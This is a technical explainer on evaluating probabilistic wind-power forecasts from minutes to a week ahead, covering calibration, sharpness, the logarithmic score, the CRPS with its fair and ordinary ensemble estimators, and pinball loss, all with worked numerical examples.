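# Evaluating Density and Quantile Forecasts from Minutes to a Week Ahead

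## Probabilistic forecasts, lead times and what a good forecast must do

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible future values of a quantity. A point forecast for a wind farm might be 40 MW at noon tomorrow. A probabilistic forecast gives the probability that output at noon will be below 40 MW, below 10 MW, or below any other level, and these probabilities together make up the predictive distribution. Weather services, central banks and grid operators issue such forecasts. They are harder to evaluate than point forecasts because the forecast is a distribution but the outcome is a single number.

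Probabilistic forecasts are usually made to support a decision. Pinson (2013), in *Wind Energy*, considers a producer who sells on the Nordic day-ahead market. The producer commits to an amount of energy for each hour of the next day, then pays a rate s for each unit of surplus or d for each unit of shortfall. To maximise expected revenue, the producer should offer the value that output will stay below with probability s/(s + d). This ratio changes with prices, so a forecaster cannot know beforehand which value a user will want, and it is safer to supply the whole distribution.

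### Four forms of the same forecast

A predictive distribution can be given as a density, a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a set of quantiles or an ensemble. The area under the density f(y) between two values is the probability that the outcome falls between them. The CDF, F(y), is the probability that the outcome is no higher than y. The quantile at level τ is the value below which the outcome should fall with probability τ, so output should fall below its 0.1 quantile one time in ten. An ensemble is a finite set of simulated outcomes, typically produced by running a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions.

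A user who has the full density or CDF can derive the other forms of the forecast. Integrating the density gives the CDF, differentiating the CDF gives the density, and inverting the CDF gives any quantile. Random draws from the distribution make an ensemble of any size. Recovering the full distribution from these other forms is harder, but users often have to do it because many providers deliver only quantiles or ensembles, as Messner, Pinson and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts*.

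Elia, the Belgian grid operator, publishes its wind forecasts with a P10 and a P90. Output has less than a 10% chance of falling below the P10 and less than a 10% chance of exceeding the P90. Up to one outcome in five can therefore fall outside this range, and users can't tell from the two values how far outside. Adding more quantiles gives more detail in the middle of the distribution but not at the ends. In *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting*, Dantas and Browell (2025) forecast the output of 73 British wind farms up to a week ahead, building some of their forecasts from 19 quantiles that run from 5% to 95% in steps of five points. To get a CDF, they draw a smooth rising curve through the 19 points and attach a separately fitted tail at each end, using a generalised Pareto distribution, a common choice for extremes. A tenth of the probability therefore depends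 on the fitted tails. They move any probability below zero or above full capacity onto those two limits. Estimating more extreme quantiles directly would need more data than most forecasters have. A year of hourly records contains 8,760 outcomes, of which only about 88 should fall below a correct 1% quantile. Pinson estimates that the difficulty affects roughly the outer 5% on each side.

An ensemble assigns no probability below its lowest member or above its highest. Once sorted, 50 members give a CDF that rises in steps of 2%, which is fine enough for most quantiles. To get a usable density, however, one has to smooth the CDF, because the slope of a step function is either zero or infinite. A common method is to replace each member with a bell curve (a kernel) and average the curves, but the members alone do not determine how wide the curves should be. Dantas and Browell base the width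 on the spread of power outputs that occur in a given state of the weather, and refit this relationship for each lead time. The logarithmic score requires a density, so its value for an ensemble depends on smoothing choices such as the kernel width.

An ensemble can show how values at different hours are related, which the other forms leave out. Each member of a weather ensemble describes one possible course of the weather over the coming days, whereas separate densities for 14:00 and 15:00 do not show whether a low value at one hour goes with a low value at the next. Decisions that depend on several hours together need such trajectories.

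### Why wind power is skewed and has lumps

A turbine's power curve, which relates its output to wind speed, is strongly nonlinear. Pinson reports that the 600 kW turbines at Klim, a wind farm in western Denmark, produce nothing below 4 m/s. Their output climbs steeply to 600 kW at 16 m/s, stays almost constant up to 25 m/s, and then drops to zero as the turbines shut down for safety. On the lower part of the climb, output grows with the cube of wind speed, according to *Forecasting*, a review by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020).

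Symmetric uncertainty in wind speed becomes asymmetric in power output when output depends on the cube of wind speed. Suppose, for simplicity, that output followed the cube up to full capacity at 16 m/s. A wind forecast of 8 m/s, give or take 2, then gives an output of about 0.13 of capacity, with a range of 0.05 to 0.24 that extends further above the centre than below. At 15 m/s, give or take 3, the centre is 0.82 and the range is 0.42 to 1, which extends further below.

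The flat stretches of the power curve concentrate probability on two values, which no smooth density can reproduce. Every wind speed below 4 m/s gives zero output, and every speed between 16 and 25 m/s gives roughly full output. *Weibull-Stationary Stochastic Differential Equations for Conditional Long-Horizon Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) gives the probability of full output as the probability that the wind reaches the turbine's rated speed (strictly, minus the chance of a storm that forces a shutdown). Models easily get this probability wrong. In that work, three versions of a simulation run for a turbine of about 2,000 kW all put the chance of output near the maximum roughly two percentage points too low.

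For a whole farm, the power curve also gives a range of outputs at each wind speed. At Klim, a 21 MW farm, output ranged from 0 to 7 MW at a measured wind speed of 5 m/s and from 6 to 15 MW at 10 m/s, mainly because output also depends on wind direction and air density. Even a perfect wind forecast would leave a distribution of possible outputs. Because the curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, the width of that distribution depends on where its centre lies, which rules out a normal distribution of fixed width.

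### The weather-front example

From here on, output is a share of capacity, between 0 and 1. Suppose a weather front has a probability of one half of reaching a wind farm by noon tomorrow. If it doesn't arrive, output will be uniformly distributed between 0.05 and 0.15. If it does, output will be uniformly distributed between 0.85 and 0.95.

The density is then 5 on each of the two ranges (half the probability over a width of 0.1) and zero elsewhere. The CDF rises from 0 to 0.5 between 0.05 and 0.15, stays flat until 0.85, and reaches 1 at 0.95. The quantile at level τ is 0.05 + τ/5 for τ below one half and 0.85 + (τ − 0.5)/5 for τ above one half. At one half, any value from 0.15 to 0.85 is a median.

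The mean is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, but output cannot be 0.5. A forecaster who minimises squared error will still issue that number and miss by at least 0.35 every time. The forecast is of little use to the producer on the Nordic market, whose best offer is 0.13 at a cost ratio s/(s + d) of 0.4 and 0.87 at a ratio of 0.6. An offer of 0.5 is as good as any other only when the ratio is exactly one half. A normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation (0.40) is also a poor forecast, because it places about 62% of its probability between 0.15 and 0.85, where output never falls, and another 21% below zero or above full capacity.

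This example also shows how much a short list of quantiles hides. The 10% and 90% quantiles are 0.07 and 0.93. A user who spreads the remaining 80% evenly between them gives the empty stretch a probability of 65%. With 19 quantiles and straight lines between them, that figure falls to between 5% and 10%, depending on which median the forecaster reported. An ensemble of 50 draws correctly leaves the stretch empty, but the number of members on each side varies by chance. The upper group will usually have between 18 and 32 members, so the apparent probability that the front arrives can range from 36% to 64%.

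The example is exaggerated, but the problem it illustrates is real. Dantas and Browell identify the arrival time of a front as a cause of high uncertainty even at short lead times, and show a case 30 hours ahead that the weather ensemble captured but a single model run did not. For air temperature two metres above the ground, *Bimodality in ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature* reports two-peaked forecasts with peaks up to 15 °C apart over some continental regions. The density at the peaks is up to four times that at the minimum between them, which lies near the ensemble mean, so the mean was unlikely but still possible.

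### Calibration and sharpness

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) set the aim of making predictive distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Dantas and Browell, among others, work from this aim. Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, so in the long run 20% of outcomes should fall below the 20% quantile. Sharpness is the concentration of the predictive distributions. It depends only on the forecasts and can be measured before any outcome is known. Sharpness has no value on its own, because a forecaster can predict an output between 0.90 and 0.91 every day, whatever the conditions.

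Calibration alone does not make a forecast good. The standard example is climatology, the long-run distribution of the variable, which a forecaster can compile from past records and issue unchanged every day. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days. For each day they drew μ, representing the current state of the atmosphere, from a standard normal distribution, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the correct distribution of outcomes over all days.

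| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the central 90% interval | Average width of that interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

Both forecasters are calibrated, so a user who checked only calibration would have no reason to prefer either. But the climatological intervals are about 41% wider and never change from day to day. Pinson finds such unconditional distributions highly valuable for choosing a wind farm's site and almost worthless for operating it.

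The weather front makes the contrast starker. Suppose that fronts like this one threaten often and arrive half the time. A forecaster who issues the two-peaked distribution on every such day is calibrated. So is a colleague who waits until measurements upwind show whether the front is coming, and then issues only the low range or only the high one. The central 90% interval shrinks from 0.88 wide (0.06 to 0.94) to 0.09. (Interval width is a crude measure for the two-peaked forecast, since most of the 0.88 is the empty stretch.)

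A forecast can also be calibrated on average and still be bad. Statnett, the Norwegian grid operator, tried several ways of putting 80% intervals around its forecasts of power flow on the cables to Denmark, where the flow has hard limits that change through the day. One method gave intervals of constant width, which contained 80% of outcomes but also included flows that were impossible under the limits at the time. A similar problem arises in theory. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration leads to the ideal forecast, but they also constructed forecasts that pass a test of average calibration while being sharper than the true distributions. They suggest that the conjecture may need a much stricter notion of calibration that holds across many subsets of the cases as well as overall.

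### Issue time, target time and lead time

Every forecast has an issue time t, when the forecaster fixes it, and a target time t + k, which it describes. The gap k is the lead time. Names such as "day-ahead" are less precise. Elia's *Wind power generation* page gives forecasts for each quarter of an hour. It updates the day-ahead forecast at 17:40 and the week-ahead forecast at 16:45, with values created at 16:00. The day-ahead forecast for noon on a Friday has a lead time of 18 hours and 20 minutes, and the week-ahead forecast for the same time has a lead time of 164 hours, counted from 16:00. But the same day-ahead forecast has a lead time of only six or seven hours for the period just after midnight that Friday. Anyone who pools results by product name therefore mixes lead times that differ by almost a day.

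From minutes to a few hours ahead, the latest measurements carry most of the information. The simplest way to use them is persistence, which assumes that the latest value will continue. Gneiting and colleagues turned persistence into a distribution for wind speed two hours ahead by shifting the latest value by each of the 19 most recent persistence errors and cutting off anything below zero. For wind power less than two hours ahead, Pinson considers it difficult to beat simple autoregressive models, which predict from a weighted sum of recent values.

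From several hours to days ahead, weather models become the main input. These used to be purely physical simulations, but the *Forecaster User Guide* from ECMWF, the European centre for medium-range forecasts, now covers a machine-learning model alongside the physical one. At first, most of the uncertainty lies in the conversion from weather to power. Dantas and Browell find that uncertainty about the weather itself typically becomes the larger part two to three days ahead, and an ensemble becomes worthwhile. By a week ahead, a forecast contains much less information about the particular day and is closer to climatology, but it is still more specific than climatology. Petropoulos and colleagues find that weather noise becomes large at about two weeks.

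The simulated forecasters illustrate the drift. If a forecaster sees, instead of μ, a signal that has correlation ρ with it and is also standard normal, the best calibrated forecast is a normal distribution centred on ρ times the signal, with variance 2 − ρ². This is the ideal forecast at ρ = 1 and climatology at ρ = 0. As ρ falls from 1 to 0, the forecast stays calibrated but its intervals widen, and most of the widening happens early in that fall. At ρ = 0.5 the central 90% interval is already 4.35 wide, against 4.65 for climatology.

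## Proper scoring rules: the logarithmic score and the CRPS

A user who judges forecasters on calibration and sharpness has to weigh two measurements against each other. A scoring rule combines them in one number, S(F, y), computed from the forecast distribution F and the outcome y. The user averages this number over many forecasts and prefers the forecaster with the lower mean. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the opposite sign, so that higher is better, but most recent work treats lower as better.

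### Why a score has to be proper

Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome follows the distribution G. If she issues F, the score she expects is the average of S(F, y) over outcomes drawn from G, or S(F, G) for short. The score is proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G,

which means that no other report has a better expected score than her honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. They credit John McCarthy, later the designer of the Lisp programming language, with the first clear statement of the definition, in 1956.

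Many sensible-looking scores fail this test. If a user scores 80% intervals on width alone, the best interval has zero width. A reward equal to the forecast density at the value that occurred also fails, though less obviously. Suppose the forecaster in the weather front example believes the front will arrive with probability 0.6. Her honest density is 4 on the low range (0.4 over a width of 0.1) and 6 on the high range, so she expects a reward of 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2. If she pretends to be certain the front will arrive, her density is 10 on the high range and she expects a higher reward of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

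| Reported chance of the front | Expected density (higher is better) | Expected logarithmic score (lower is better) | Expected CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 5.2 | −1.63 | 0.201 |
| 90% | 5.8 | −1.32 | 0.270 |
| 100% | 6.0 | infinite | 0.323 |

Under the density reward, she expects to score higher by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery give a similar example with a standard normal outcome. An honest forecaster expects a reward of 0.28, but one who issues a flat density between −0.5 and 0.5 expects 0.38, even though 62% of outcomes fall outside that range. The logarithmic score and the CRPS, defined below, are both strictly proper, so a forecaster expects the best score only by reporting honestly.

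Gneiting and Raftery also reject a score that some statisticians use to choose between models, the squared error of the forecast mean plus the forecast variance. If a front is equally likely to arrive or not, the honest two-peaked forecast has an expected score of 0.32, while a forecast that is certain of 0.5, an impossible output, gets a better score of 0.16. Dropping the variance term makes the score proper but not strictly proper, because squared error depends only on the forecast mean and both forecasts then have the same expected score.

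Propriety guarantees only that the best possible forecast scores at least as well on average as any other. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the ranking of two imperfect forecasters can depend on which proper score is used, even with unlimited data. Skill scores are generally improper even when they are built from a proper score, because they divide by the score of a reference forecast. For skill scores based on the Brier score, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from a dishonest forecast becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, and Gneiting and Raftery think that similar arguments may hold for other scores.

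### Entropy and divergence

The expected score of any forecast splits into two parts:

S(F, G) = H(G) + d(F, G).

The entropy H(G) = S(G, G) is the expected score of a perfect forecast, and it depends only on how uncertain the outcome is. The divergence d(F, G) is the extra penalty for issuing F when G is true. Propriety means this penalty is never negative. A forecaster can reduce the divergence but not the entropy, so a mean score from a calm month is a poor guide to skill in a stormy one. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations.

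The entropy of a proper score is always concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, and any smooth concave function is the entropy of some proper score. A yes-or-no event shows why. The function H(p) = p(1 − p) forms an arch over the probabilities from 0 to 1. When a forecaster reports p, her score is the height of the tangent to the arch at p, measured at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. These heights are (1 − p)² and p², which give the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome coded as 1 or 0. If the true probability is q, her expected score is the tangent's height at q. The tangent never drops below the arch and touches it at q only if p = q, so her expected score is lowest when she reports q.

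Concavity also means that a forecaster who receives more information and uses it correctly can't expect a worse score under any proper scoring rule.

### The logarithmic score

For a forecast with density f, the logarithmic score is

LogS(f, y) = −ln f(y).

To see that it is proper, let g be the true density. The expected penalty for issuing f in place of g is

∫ g(y) ln[g(y)/f(y)] dy,

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two densities. The inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, with t = f/g, shows that this is at least ∫ g (1 − f/g) dy. That equals 1 minus the probability that f gives to the outcomes g allows, which cannot be negative. The inequality is exact only at t = 1, so the penalty vanishes only if f and g agree (apart from isolated points).

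The entropy is −∫ g ln g dy, the Shannon entropy of information theory. For the weather front with even odds, the density is 5 wherever output can fall, so the entropy is −ln 5 = −1.61. The colleague who waits to see whether the front is coming has a density of 10 and an entropy of −ln 10 = −2.30. The difference, ln 2 = 0.69, is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. This gain is 0.69 nats with natural logarithms, or exactly one bit with logarithms to base 2.

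The logarithmic score depends on the unit of output. At a 100 MW farm, a density of 5 per unit of capacity is a density of 0.05 per megawatt, so changing the unit to megawatts raises the score from −1.61 to 3.00. The score of every forecast for that farm rises by the same ln 100, so the differences between forecasters stay the same. A forecaster whose mean score is 0.69 lower than another's gave the outcomes twice the density, in geometric average.

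The logarithmic score is local, because it depends on the forecast only through the density at the value that occurred. José Bernardo showed in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, it is the only proper local score, up to a change of scale and a term that depends only on the outcome. To see roughly why, let the score be a function s of the forecast density f(y), and let g be the density the forecaster believes. The forecaster chooses f to minimise the expected score ∫ g s(f) dy while keeping the total probability at 1, which requires g × s′(f) to be the same at every outcome. For the honest forecast f = g to be the best choice, s′(g) must be a constant divided by g, so s must be logarithmic.

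Bernardo considered locality a virtue because he thought only the probability given to a small interval around the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable, and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for probability placed near the outcome. If output was 0.40, a forecast with a narrow peak at 0.41 might get the same logarithmic score as one with a peak at 0.90.

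### Zero density and lumps of probability

Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single outcome in a region of zero density makes the mean logarithmic score infinite, however good the other forecasts were. An output of 0.16 would do this to the two-peaked forecast, whose low range ends at 0.15. The penalty is arguably deserved, since the forecaster declared the value impossible, but it also allows one faulty measurement to decide a comparison. A simple safeguard is to mix a little of a broad distribution into the forecast. If the forecaster gives 1% of her probability to a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, her density is at least 0.01 everywhere and her worst possible score is 4.6. On the two ranges where she expects output to fall, this raises her score by less than 0.01.

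A lump of probability at a single value, such as exactly zero output, causes the reverse problem. Suppose a forecaster gives zero output a probability of 0.1 and spreads it over a width of one millionth. The density there is 100,000, and she scores −11.5 whenever the farm produces nothing. With a width of one billionth she scores −18.4. By narrowing the width further, she can lower her mean score without limit while knowing nothing more about the wind. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a 2005 forecasting competition, where the outcomes were discrete but the entrants submitted densities.

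The remedy is to score each lump by its probability. The score is then −ln P(zero) when output is zero, −ln P(full) when it is at capacity, and −ln f(y) otherwise, where f integrates to the remaining probability. The proof of propriety still works once a sum over the lumps is added to the integral. All forecasters have to use the same list of lumps, and the evaluator has to decide how close to capacity a measured output must be to count as full. Gneiting and Raftery discuss this approach for rainfall, which is often exactly zero, but find scoring the CDF directly more compelling.

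### The CRPS in two forms

The value F(x) of the CDF at a threshold x is a forecast of a yes-or-no event, so the Brier score can grade it. The CRPS adds up these grades over all thresholds:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is no higher than x and 0 otherwise. Each Brier score is best in expectation when F(x) is the true probability, and therefore so is the integral. The CRPS is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean, which includes every forecast of wind power. Because it uses no density, a lump at zero is just a step in the CDF. (An integral of pinball losses over all quantile levels gives the same score, up to a factor of 2.) A user who cares mostly about high output can weight the thresholds inside the integral, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation of a software package, explains.

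The second form uses two independent draws, X and X′, from the forecast:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance between a random draw from the forecast and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Subtracting it offsets part of the penalty that an honest forecaster receives in the first term for spreading her probability.

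The two forms agree because the distance between two numbers is the total length of the thresholds that separate them. A threshold x below the outcome separates X from y with probability F(x) and X from X′ with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)), so it contributes F − F(1 − F) = F² to the second form. A threshold above the outcome separates X from y with probability 1 − F(x), so it contributes (1 − F) − F(1 − F) = (1 − F)². These contributions are the Brier scores in the first form.

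If the forecast is a single value c, then X and X′ always equal c, the second term is zero, and the CRPS is the absolute error |c − y|. The score therefore has the same units as the variable, megawatts or share of capacity, and a user can compare a point forecast directly with a distribution. For a front with even odds, the point forecast of 0.5 has an expected absolute error of 0.40, and the two-peaked forecast with those odds has an expected CRPS of 0.21.

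Gneiting and Raftery give a formula for a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ for the density and CDF of the standard normal distribution, the CRPS is

σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ].

A normal forecast with standard deviation σ has a CRPS of 0.23σ even when the outcome equals the forecast mean, because the forecast also gave probability to other values. If the forecast distribution is correct, the expected CRPS is σ/√π, or 0.56σ. In the simulation, the ideal and climatological forecasters have standard deviations of 1 and √2, so their expected CRPS values are 0.56 and 0.80. Their expected logarithmic scores are 1.42 and 1.77. Both scores therefore distinguish the two forecasters, which a coverage check could not do because both are calibrated.

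The entropy of the CRPS is ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx, and its divergence is

d(F, G) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx,

the integrated squared difference between the forecast CDF and the true one. Swapping F and G leaves it unchanged, which is not true of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty for a modest error is small. If a forecaster gives the front a 60% chance when the truth is 50%, the divergence is 0.008, on top of an entropy of 0.208. Random variation in the outcomes easily hides a difference of that size unless the evaluation covers many cases.

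Proper scores give little information about extremes. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, under weak conditions on the score, every distribution has another with different tail behavior and an arbitrarily close expected score. A good mean score is therefore poor evidence that the fitted tails beyond the 5% and 95% quantiles are right.

### A five-member ensemble by hand

Suppose an ensemble forecasts outputs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the farm then produces 0.4. If each member has a probability of one fifth, the forecast CDF is a step function, and the threshold form of the CRPS becomes a short sum.

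| Thresholds x | Share of members at or below x | Outcome at or below x | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.036 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.016 |

Thresholds outside the ensemble's range contribute nothing here, so the CRPS is 0.088.

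The second form gives the same answer. The distances from the members to the outcome are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.24. The ten distances between different members add up to 3.8, and counting each pair in both orders gives 7.6. Dividing by 2 × 5² gives 0.152, and 0.24 − 0.152 = 0.088.

### Ordinary and fair estimators

For an ensemble of M members, the calculation above is

(1/M) Σ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

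The double sum includes M pairings of a member with itself, all at distance zero. If the members are random draws from a distribution, these zeros make the ensemble look less spread out than that distribution. The fair estimator corrects this by replacing 1/(2M²) with 1/(2M(M − 1)). In the example, the spread term rises from 0.152 to 7.6/40 = 0.19, and the score falls from 0.088 to 0.05.

The correction matters because the ordinary estimator gives better scores to overconfident ensembles. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, drew members from normal distributions with the correct mean and varied their standard deviation. On average, the ordinary CRPS was best when the standard deviation was 0.38 times the true value for two members, 0.63 times for four and 0.79 times for eight. The same calculation gives 0.96 for 50 members, so the bias is small in a large ensemble. The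 fair CRPS was best, on average, at the true standard deviation for every ensemble size.

The expected ordinary CRPS of a perfect ensemble of M members is 1 + 1/M times the entropy, which puts it 10% above the entropy for ten members and 2% above for 50. If a forecasting centre moves from ten members to 50 without changing its model, its ordinary CRPS improves by about 7%.

Whether to count that improvement depends on what the user wants to measure. The ordinary estimator scores the ensemble as delivered, with a probability of 1/M on each member, so it rewards a larger ensemble for its size. scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts* explains that the package uses it by default because decision-makers generally have only the members to work with. The fair estimator estimates the score of the distribution the members were drawn from, which is the score an infinitely large ensemble would get. It suits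 comparisons between forecasting models run with different numbers of members. The fair score plus the fair spread term divided by m estimates the score at any other ensemble size m. With 50 members, the ensemble in the example would be expected to score 0.05 + 0.19/50, or about 0.054.

Papers differ in which version they use. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) uses the fair version to compare products with different ensemble sizes. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) uses the ordinary one to compare ensembles of ten with larger ones, so part of any improvement comes from ensemble size alone. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) also uses the fair version, but its printed formula lacks the factor of ½ in the spread term. This is probably a misprint, since a score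 computed that way would reward unlimited spread. The choice of version does not always change how forecasts rank. For two sets of seasonal rainfall forecasts, Ferro found that the correction lowered the CRPS from 51 to 49 mm a month for one and from 42 to 39 for the other.

The fair estimator needs members that behave like independent draws, and those of some ensembles do not. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced a machine-learning weather model, kept the ordinary estimator because its larger ensembles would have had to reuse the same limited set of starting conditions. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) had a similar problem when comparing 200 members with a benchmark of ten, and reduced the 200 to ten of their quantiles. This still favours the larger ensemble, because ten random draws from a correct normal distribution score 10% worse on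 average than the distribution itself, while ten evenly spaced quantiles score less than 1% worse.

Dependence does more harm when a developer uses the fair CRPS as a training target. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods ...*, studied corrections that adjust each member using the ensemble mean, which makes the members depend on one another. His formulas show that if a five-member ensemble is already reliable and the predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather vary equally, the correction with the best fair CRPS stretches the members' distances from their mean by 56%. This makes the forecast worse even though its score improves. Roberts found the same tendency towards too much spread in a neural network that lets members exchange information, and avoided it with a design that processes each member separately.

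The fair estimator also gives zero weight to the distance of the outermost member on each side of the outcome. An equivalent formula in Waghmare and Ziegel shows this. It multiplies each member's distance from the outcome by the number of members further out on the same side, adds up the products, and divides by M(M − 1)/2. In the example, the nonzero products are 0.2 × 1, 0.1 × 2 and 0.1 × 1, which add up to 0.5, and dividing by 10 gives 0.05 again. If four members equal the outcome exactly, the fifth can be anywhere and the ensemble still gets a perfect score of zero. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (Ephrati and Woodfield, 2025) describes an "almost fair" CRPS that other developers adopted to avoid this problem when training a weather model.

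### Why an ensemble has no logarithmic score of its own

The five members above put all their probability on five points, none of which is the outcome, 0.4. Without smoothing, the density at the outcome is zero and the logarithmic score is infinite. The evaluator therefore has to smooth the ensemble before scoring it, and the choice of smoothing method changes the score by more than 10 nats in this example.

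| Method of smoothing | Density at 0.4 | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve of standard deviation 0.02 on each member | 0.00003 | 10.42 |
| Bell curve of standard deviation 0.05 on each member | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Bell curve of standard deviation 0.1 on each member | 1.08 | −0.08 |
| One normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation (0.32) | 1.26 | −0.23 |

Every row uses the same members and outcome. The single normal distribution scores best because the outcome happens to equal the ensemble mean, though it puts about a tenth of its probability below zero. With real forecasts, an evaluator can choose the smoothing width using past data, but the score then measures the ensemble and the smoothing together. Ferro makes this point about any method that converts an ensemble into a distribution before scoring.

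Ensemble size also affects the logarithmic score, because a mean and standard deviation estimated from a few members are uncertain. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), where "Ignorance" is another name for the logarithmic score, derives a correction for ensembles that the evaluator converts to normal distributions and recommends it for comparing ensembles of different sizes. *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024) covers forecasts of several variables at once, issued as multivariate normal distributions. These corrections remove the effect of ensemble size, but they assume a normal distribution, which suits few wind power forecasts.

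## Pinball loss for quantile forecasts

A user who receives only quantiles needs extra assumptions to compute the logarithmic score or the CRPS. The pinball loss grades a quantile directly. If a forecaster issues q as the quantile at level τ and the outcome is y, the loss is

(1{y ≤ q} − τ)(q − y),

with 1{y ≤ q} defined as for the CRPS. An outcome above the quantile costs τ per unit of distance, and an outcome below it costs 1 − τ.

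Suppose a forecaster puts the 90% quantile of a wind farm's output at 0.8. If output turns out to be 0.9, the loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If output is 0.3, the distance is five times as large but the loss is only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Most outcomes should fall below a 90% quantile, some of them far below, so the loss gives those distances a small weight. For the median (τ = 0.5), distances above and below have equal weight, and the loss is half the absolute error.

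### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected loss

Let F be the true CDF of the outcome, and suppose the forecaster raises q slightly. Her loss grows at the rate 1 − τ if the outcome is below q, which has probability F(q), and shrinks at the rate τ otherwise. The derivative of her expected loss is therefore

(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

This is negative when q is too low and positive when it is too high, so the expected loss is smallest where F(q) = τ. Statisticians call a score with this property consistent for the quantile. If F is flat at height τ, as it is at the median of the weather front example, every value on the flat stretch minimises the expected loss. Quantile regression, a standard way to produce quantile forecasts, therefore fits a model by minimising the total pinball loss on past data.

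The penalty for a slightly wrong quantile is small because the expected loss is nearly flat near its minimum. For a standard normal outcome, the true 90% quantile is 1.28 and has an expected loss of 0.175. A forecast of 1.00 is actually the 84% quantile, but its expected loss is 0.183, only about 4% higher. The error is much clearer from a count of how often outcomes exceed the forecast, which would be 16% of the time instead of 10%.

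### From pinball loss to the CRPS

Averaging the pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1, and doubling the result, gives the CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ (q(τ) − y)(1{y ≤ q(τ)} − τ) dτ,

where F is now the forecast CDF and q(τ) is its quantile at level τ. To see why, split each pinball loss into contributions from the thresholds x that lie between the outcome and the quantile. A threshold above the outcome lies between them at every level τ greater than F(x), and contributes 1 − τ each time. Over all those levels the contributions add up to (1 − F(x))²/2. A threshold below the outcome contributes τ at every level up to F(x), which adds up to F(x)²/2. Doubling these amounts gives the Brier scores that make up the CRPS.

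A point forecast provides a quick check on the factor of 2. If every quantile equals c and the outcome y is higher, the pinball loss at level τ is τ(y − c). Its average over τ is half the absolute error, whereas the CRPS of a point forecast is the whole absolute error. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) omits the 2 from both the integral and the definition of the pinball loss, so its formula gives half the CRPS. Other papers include the 2 in the definition of the loss. Readers comparing scores across papers should check for this factor first, since omitting it can make a forecast look twice as good.

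The CRPS of an ensemble can be computed exactly as a finite sum of pinball losses. In the earlier example, the five members 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 serve as quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With an outcome of 0.4, their pinball losses are 0.03, 0.06, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.05. The mean is 0.044, and doubling it gives 0.088, the ordinary CRPS of that ensemble.

### What a list of levels leaves out

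Forecasters usually issue quantiles at 9, 19 or 99 evenly spaced levels, and evaluators average the pinball loss over those levels. The table shows how this averaging affects the score of a correct forecast when the outcome is standard normal.

| Levels | Doubled mean pinball loss | Outcomes beyond the outermost quantiles | Share of the expected CRPS from levels beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (10% to 90%) | 0.617 | 20% | 7% |
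| 19 (5% to 95%) | 0.591 | 10% | 2% |
| 99 (1% to 99%) | 0.570 | 2% | 0.1% |
| All levels (CRPS) | 0.564 | none | none |

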